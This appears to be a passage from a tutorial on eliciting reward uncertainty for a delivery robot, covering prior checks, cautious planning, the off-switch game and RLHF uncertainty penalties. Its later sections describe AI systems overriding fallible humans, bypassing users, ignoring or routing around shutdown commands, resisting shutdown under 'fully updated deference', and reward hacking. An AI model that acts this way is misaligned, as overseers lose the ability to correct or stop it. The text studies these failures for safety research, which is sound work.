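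The second result seems closer to Anna's case, since nobody is choosing her mistakes to fool the learner. But an active learner can accidentally give her mistakes more weight. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows that the choice of questions changes how much each of a judge's biases counts. The paper studies language models as judges, but the same would happen if Anna were least reliable about the school gate and the learner kept asking about it.

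A team can try to influence people to give feedback that fits its preference model, rather than changing the model to fit them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this for two common models of how people compare behaviours. In the partial-return model, people prefer the clip that collected more reward. In the regret model, they prefer the clip with the better decisions. If a robot squeezes past a child without causing harm, only the regret model counts the poor decision against it.

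Participants first learned the scoring rules of a small delivery game, then compared pairs of routes. There were about ten people in each group.

| What the researchers changed | Answers closer to the partial-return model? | Answers closer to the regret model? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained people to apply the model | Yes | Yes |
| Trained them in one game, tested them in another | Yes | No |
| Changed only the wording of the question | Yes, slightly | Slightly, but not significantly |

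When people's answers agreed more closely with a model, the learned rewards were usually better. But people trained on partial return followed it closely, and the learner did worse with their answers than with those of untrained people. The researchers attribute this to an identifiability problem. In a version of the game with random events, a question designed to encourage a third model instead shifted people significantly towards the regret model.

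Untrained people were already closer to the regret model, so a team might do best to assume that model and ask Anna, "Which trip shows better decision-making?" Asking this takes almost no work, whereas training people to calculate regret seemed to tire them. Unlike the participants, Anna also doesn't know exactly what each outcome is worth, and training her to apply a formula might change what she thinks she wants.

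### Checks before and during training

The first check uses simulated answers, so it needs no feedback from Anna. The team draws a rate from the prior, simulates her answers to the planned questions, updates the prior on them, and repeats this a thousand times. If the learner's 90% ranges contain the drawn rate much more or less than 90% of the time, the software has a bug. The team should then repeat the exercise with rates that are unlikely under the prior. With a true rate of 200 and a budget of five answers, the estimate from the narrow prior ends up at about 80 seconds, so the robot would still take the school-gate shortcut. The team then needs either a wider prior or more questions.

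Once real answers arrive, the team can test whether they are surprising under the prior. Penn's software uses the statistic

*z* = (average answer − prior centre) / √(prior variance + variance of the average answer)

with everything on the log scale for the robot. It converts *z* into the probability of a gap at least this large if the prior were right. For the narrow prior, two answers that average 200 give a *z* of 2.0 and a probability of 0.045. Five give 0.003. The test therefore raises the alarm well before the ninth answer moves the estimate past 90. For Anna's own prior, five such answers give 0.19, because her range already allowed for 200.

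Penn's software reports four other measures of conflict, but all five depend on the same gap, so they are not independent evidence. The software's default threshold is 0.05, though such tests usually have too little data for a firm conclusion either way. A conflict also doesn't show whether the prior or the model of Anna's answers is wrong.

The team should test related weights together. Anna expected her rates for near misses and blocked ramps to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.59. Suppose precise feedback puts the near-miss rate 1.2 standard deviations above its median and the blocked-ramp rate 1.2 below. Neither result is surprising alone, since her prior gives a 0.23 probability of a rate landing at least that far from its median. But it gives only a 0.03 probability of a pair at least this unlikely, so she may have been wrong about how the two rates are connected.

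Next, the team doubles the spread of the prior and repeats the update with five answers that average 200. Anna's estimate rises from 166 to 190, and the robot avoids the shortcut with either spread. The narrow prior's estimate rises from 80 to 117, which changes the route. When the route depends on the prior's spread, the team should collect more answers before relying on the estimate.

None of these checks will find an objective that has no term in the reward. To find one, the team has to look at the answers that the learner can't explain. In 2020, Andreea Bobu and colleagues proposed that a robot estimate how well its best available reward explains each correction a person makes. A poor fit suggests that the robot's list of features is incomplete, so the robot should learn less from that correction. A standard learner would adjust its existing weights to fit the correction anyway.

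Suppose the fitted reward predicts 17 of Anna's 20 choices between daytime trips but only 11 of 20 at night. If it were 85% accurate at night too, it would predict 11 or fewer correctly in about one of every 750 sets of 20 choices. She may be careless at night, or she may care about noise, which the reward leaves out. Showing her the same night trips again can distinguish these explanations. If her answers change, she is probably unsure. If they stay the same and the learner still can't predict them, the reward is probably missing a term.

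Another sign is that more answers stop helping. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, a learner that assumed the reward was a weighted sum of features got stuck above 10% error, while a more flexible one kept improving on the same task. The true reward wasn't a weighted sum, so the plateau didn't necessarily mean that features were missing. The team should therefore try a more flexible formula before looking for new objectives.

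The team should interview Anna again if the answers conflict with her prior, if widening the prior changes an important route, or if a group of her choices remains unexplained. They should also interview her before the robot moves to streets where a weight that feedback has barely updated will start to matter. The team should set these conditions before training, because people are tempted to explain away awkward results when a launch is near.

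In the second interview, Anna may well say that her old range was too low and replace it with 80 to 400 seconds. The new range already reflects the answers she has given, so combining it with those answers would count them twice. The team should either keep the original prior and use all the answers, or start from the new range and use only later answers. A new term, such as noise, needs its own prior. The team can reuse the old night-time answers to learn about it, as long as Anna gives her range for noise before she sees which of those answers the learner failed to predict.

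## How the spread of the prior changes what the system does

The learner now has a distribution over *w*, and the robot has to pick a route. The standard rule is to pick the route with the highest expected reward, and newcomers are often surprised that this rule ignores the spread. Suppose a route has *d* seconds of delay and *m* near misses. Its expected reward is

E[−*d* − *w* × *m*] = −*d* − E[*w*] × *m*

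so only the mean of *w* matters. Anna's rough prior on 20, 60 and 180 has a mean of 80. A robot with that prior takes exactly the same routes as one whose designer is certain that *w* is 80.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that this result holds only if the robot can't learn any more about its reward. A robot that has finished training and can't contact anyone meets that condition. Training can have the same effect. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) notes that standard methods often collapse to average behaviour when they train on a distribution of reward functions.

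Anna's range still helps the team find the mean, which is 86 seconds with her log-scale spread of 0.84 but would be 61 with a spread of 0.2. Once the team knows the mean, the rest of the interview doesn't change what this robot does. Beyond its effect on the mean, the spread matters only if the robot plans cautiously or can find out more before it acts.

### Planning for bad cases

The robot that avoided lava in *Inverse Reward Design* sampled possible weights from its posterior and chose the route with the highest worst-case score across those samples. In their appendix, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare two versions of this rule. One uses the sampled weights that are worst for the route as a whole, and the other picks the worst weights separately at each step.

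Suppose the sample has two candidates. The first gives a penalty of 240 seconds for a near miss and 10 for humming under a window, and the second gives penalties of 30 and 100. A route with one near miss and one window totals 250 seconds under the first and 130 under the second. A robot that uses the higher total for the whole route counts 250, so it prefers this route to a detour of 300 seconds. A robot that uses the higher penalty at each step counts 240 + 100 = 340 and takes the detour, although neither candidate gives a total that high.

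The step-by-step version did substantially better in preliminary tests. The researchers suspect this was because of the sampling. In a small sample of candidate objectives, each kind of terrain may have a high penalty under at least one candidate, even if no single candidate gives them all high penalties.

Worst-case planning also depends on how many candidates the software draws. The highest of ten draws from Anna's prior is typically about 210 seconds, and the highest of a thousand is about 890. Changing the number of draws, a setting nobody discussed with her, could therefore make the robot about four times as cautious.

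A more basic problem is that the worst case has to be measured against a baseline. With Anna's rough prior, the choice at the school gate depends on which route the team uses as that baseline, with a value of zero.

| Route that counts as zero | Route scored | *w* = 20 | *w* = 60 | *w* = 180 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going round | Shortcut | +70 | +30 | −90 | −90 |
| Shortcut | Going round | −70 | −30 | +90 | −70 |

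If going round counts as zero, the shortcut's worst case is −90 and the robot goes round. If the shortcut counts as zero, going round has a worst case of −70 and the robot takes the shortcut. A robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut in both cases, because it is 10 seconds better on average.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. The first gives the robot's starting position a score of zero under every candidate, so a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. This is sensible in a grid world but less so on a pavement, where a stationary robot can block a wheelchair. The second uses the average features of the behaviour that the draft reward produced in training, so an uncertain robot tries to repeat that behaviour. The third compares each route with the other routes available under the same candidate. The second worked best, probably because the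 test maps closely resembled the training maps. The team expects the best choice to vary with the situation.

Conditional value at risk is a milder rule that averages over a chosen share of the worst cases. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) suggest it for heavy-tailed distributions. The table shows the value of *w* the robot would act on, with going round counted as zero.

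| Cases averaged | Anna's prior (spread 0.84) | Narrow prior (spread 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 86 | 61 |
| Worst half | 137 | 71 |
| Worst 10% | 283 | 86 |
| Worst 1% | 590 | 102 |

With Anna's prior, the robot stops taking the school-gate shortcut once it gives bad cases slightly more weight, but with the narrow prior it takes the shortcut even when it plans for the worst 10%. A cautious rule can't make up for an overconfident designer, because its bad cases come from the designer's own range.

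Caution also keeps the robot away from unfamiliar things that might be good. Suppose a new path through a park saves 60 seconds, but there is a 10% chance that Anna objects to robots in the park, which would be as bad as losing 100 seconds. The path is worth 50 seconds on average, but a worst-case planner never takes it. Anna then never sees footage of the park, so the robot never learns that she wouldn't have minded. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be a better use of the distribution than cautious planning.

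### When asking is worth the delay

Suppose the robot can stop before the school gate and ask Anna whether to take the shortcut. For now, assume that she answers according to her intended objective and that asking costs nothing. Without asking, a robot with her full prior takes the shortcut, because the mean of 86 is below 90. Asking helps only if she says no, which has a probability of 0.315. In those cases, the near miss is on average 84 seconds worse than the delay it saves. Asking is therefore worth

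0.315 × 84 ≈ 26 seconds

With the narrow prior, the chance that she says no is 0.021, and the average loss avoided when she does is 7 seconds, so asking is worth about 0.15 seconds. The next table adds the spreads from other question formats in Anna's interview. The median is 60 in every row.

| Log-scale spread | Source | Route without asking | Chance her answer changes it | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
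| 0.20 | Overconfident designer | Shortcut | 2% | 0.15 seconds |
| 0.60 | Quartiles | Shortcut | 25% | 11 seconds |
| 0.84 | 5%, 50% and 95% points | Shortcut | 32% | 26 seconds |
| 1.06 | Four-step question | Goes round | 65% | 32 seconds |

If the robot has to wait ten seconds for a reply, it should ask in every row except the first. An overconfident prior removes the reason to ask exactly when asking would help most. If Anna would eventually endorse a rate of 200, every trip the robot takes through the shortcut without asking is 110 seconds worse than going round.

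The calculation covers a single trip. If the robot can reuse an answer for a thousand trips, that answer is worth about 150 seconds even under the narrow prior, so a robot that plans that far ahead would still ask. The team should check whether its software counts later trips when it calculates the value of a question.

GX-Chen and colleagues build a similar idea into training. They sample several actions, take the highest score any of them gets under each possible reward function, and average those scores. If several reward functions are equally likely and each has a different best action, the best policy chooses all of those actions equally often. This suits a language model that offers a user several drafts, and it would suit a robot that showed Anna two routes and let her choose. But a robot that has to choose the route itself gains nothing on average from picking at random.

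One reason to calibrate the prior, rather than make it as wide as possible, is that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in their off-switch paper, with a simulated designer who programs a robot for customers she hasn't met. The robot produced the most value when the spread of its beliefs matched the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait for approval, but its usefulness fell, and fell more sharply when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance, because a robot that is too uncertain asks too often to be useful.

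### Leaving the off switch alone

The off-switch game applies the same arithmetic to correction. A robot is considering an action and doesn't know how much the human values it. It can act without letting her stop it, switch itself off, which has a value of zero, or announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. If the human always makes the right choice and the action could be either good or bad, waiting has the highest expected value. For Anna's robot, the value of leaving the switch working is the same 26 seconds.

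People make mistakes, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a formula for a fallible human. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a bell curve, its incentive to wait is

variance × *s* − |mean| × *c*

Here *s* is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as it gets better, and *c* is the probability that she overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch went off at random. The first term goes to zero as the variance does, so a robot that is certain of its objective will override anyone it considers fallible. This is sometimes right, as in the paper's example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

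Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that a small share of wrong answers can make asking worse than acting. In the example, an assistant thinks the value of booking a hotel is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if every answer is correct. If the assistant expects more than about 1.2% of answers to be wrong, it does better to book without asking.

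The same calculation for the delivery robot gives a limit of about 0.5% with the narrow prior and 46% with Anna's. In Boerstler and colleagues' kidney studies, people departed from their usual answer on controversial pairs 10% to 18% of the time. If Anna is that inconsistent, a robot with her prior should still obey her at the school gate, but one with the narrow prior would calculate that ignoring her is better.

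Neth distinguishes listening from deferring. An agent that maximises expected reward never lowers its expected reward by hearing a free answer if it can then act as it likes, but it may hear "no" and carry on anyway. Under other decision rules, an agent may not even listen. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes sometimes refuse free information because they also give extra weight to the chance that it will mislead them. A team that makes its robot risk-averse should therefore test whether the robot still asks.

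Another objection is that the robot may know things that the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. Each combination is equally likely.

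| User's system | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should approve only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The best assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational user half the time. In some games, giving the user more information makes the best assistant defer less. The delivery robot has private information whenever its sensors detect a child whom Anna's screen doesn't show.

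### When the prior is wrong

These arguments all assume that the robot's prior is reasonable. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a system with a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. The error makes the system treat a loss of 50 as a gain of 54, and the loss is possible in half of the cases where the error occurs. The resulting 5% chance of losing 50 is an expected loss of 2.5. The human can gain at most 2, so no instructions she gives can make the system worth running. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty system expects to gain by ignoring it.

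The delivery robot would behave the same way if the team cut its prior off at 85 seconds. The chance that *w* exceeds 90 would be zero, asking about the shortcut would be worth nothing, and the robot would interpret Anna's "stop" as a slip.

In Carey's example, hard-coding obedience to the shutdown command raises the value of the game to 0.9. But the faulty version of the system takes a path where the command doesn't reach it, if one is available. Rewarding the system for accepting shutdown is also unreliable. If the reward is too large, the system shuts down even when it is working properly. If the reward only makes up for what the system would lose, a trivial benefit is enough for it to avoid the button. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists both causing shutdown and blocking it among the behaviors to rule out in a safe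 agent.

The forum post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* replies that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, although some are more fragile than others. This is true, but people want an off switch mainly for when something else has gone wrong. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the prior doesn't. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly gives deference its own reward term, ranked above the task, so that deference doesn't depend on uncertainty about the task.

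The most debated objection is that a robot that has learned everything it can from Anna's answers has no further reason to defer to her. If it can foresee this, it may resist being switched off now so that it can finish learning and then act. MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, raised this problem, called fully updated deference, against the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal to make AI systems uncertain about human preferences. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) prints an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell.

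Russell answers that MIRI's example works only because its prior gives the true human objective a probability of zero. A broad prior would let the system converge on the true objective, and until then it would act cautiously and ask permission. Even if it settled on an objective that gave people only 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably be far better off than without it. Yudkowsky replies that a system stops exploring when more evidence isn't worth collecting, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expects any learning rule that people currently know how to write to settle far from human values. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, concludes that their core disagreement is whether the system could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

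If the delivery robot's reward has no term for blocked ramps, the robot can learn *w* exactly, stop asking, and still leave wheelchair users stuck. Good elicitation makes this less likely by finding missing objectives and keeping extreme rates possible, but it can't guarantee that the prior includes the true objective. The team should use the spread to decide when the robot asks, and also fit a stop button that works regardless of what the robot has inferred.

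### Uncertainty penalties in current training

Developers of language models already use a kind of spread in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a reward model on people's comparisons of responses, then train the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting behaviour. The language model may learn to produce responses that score highly without being good, which is called reward hacking. A common defence is to train several reward models and distrust responses whose scores differ widely between them.

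Developers combine the models' scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami and colleagues show that all three are versions or approximations of one formula. With *r* for the reward and *t* for a setting that controls caution, the adjusted reward is

−*t* × ln E[exp(−*r* / *t*)]

A very large *t* gives the average, and a *t* close to zero gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula becomes the average minus variance/(2*t*).

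The bell-curve version can go wrong when a few models disagree with the rest. Suppose eight of ten models score a response at 1 and two score it at −1. With *t* at 0.2, the full formula gives −0.68, but the bell-curve version gives −1.18, lower than any model's score. The full formula fails on Anna's lognormal prior, whose tail is so heavy that the penalty for any chance of a near miss is infinite, so conditional value at risk is the better choice there.

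Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, but they describe what such penalties need to work. The spread must match the reward model's real errors, and a variance estimated from only five models is typically off by about 71%. The usual training data also discard useful information about confidence, since someone who is 51% sure that one response is better produces the same label as someone who is 99% sure. Anna could avoid this by giving a probability with each verdict, as she did in her interview.

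*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* reports that penalties led to up to 93.6% fewer reward hacking incidents than standard methods, in tests that included grid worlds and simulated walking robots. Safety violations stayed near zero when the researcher added 10% to 30% noise to the ratings. But the three annotators were simulated, and the method assumes that rewards are most wrong where its annotators or its own value estimates disagree most.

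That assumption is doubtful for ensembles. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Hahami et al., 2026) cites a 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving in which the disagreement between reward models was only weakly related to their errors. Gleave and Irving thought this was partly because all the reward models were built from the same language model and so shared mistakes, as repeated answers from one model do. The 2026 paper also cites earlier work in which taking the lowest score did worse than averaging when the ensemble was small or its members were too alike.

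Other recent methods get their uncertainty from similar sources. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises responses whose internal features differ from those the language model produced before reinforcement learning. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates uncertainty with ensembles or by prompting a language model.

All of these methods derive uncertainty from models, data or simulated ratings, not from asking designers how sure they are. An ensemble can show where comparisons are scarce, which Anna might not know. But if none of its reward models has a term for noise, the ensemble will show no uncertainty about a robot humming under a bedroom window, however unsure Anna is.

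A team could combine the two by starting each reward model from a different draw from Anna's prior. The models would then disagree about near misses as much as she is unsure about them, until feedback resolved the disagreement. This is easy when the reward is a weighted sum with a few terms. In a large neural network, no single number corresponds to *w*, so the team would first have to train each model on comparisons simulated from its own draw. It would then need to check that the models still disagree after training on the same real feedback.
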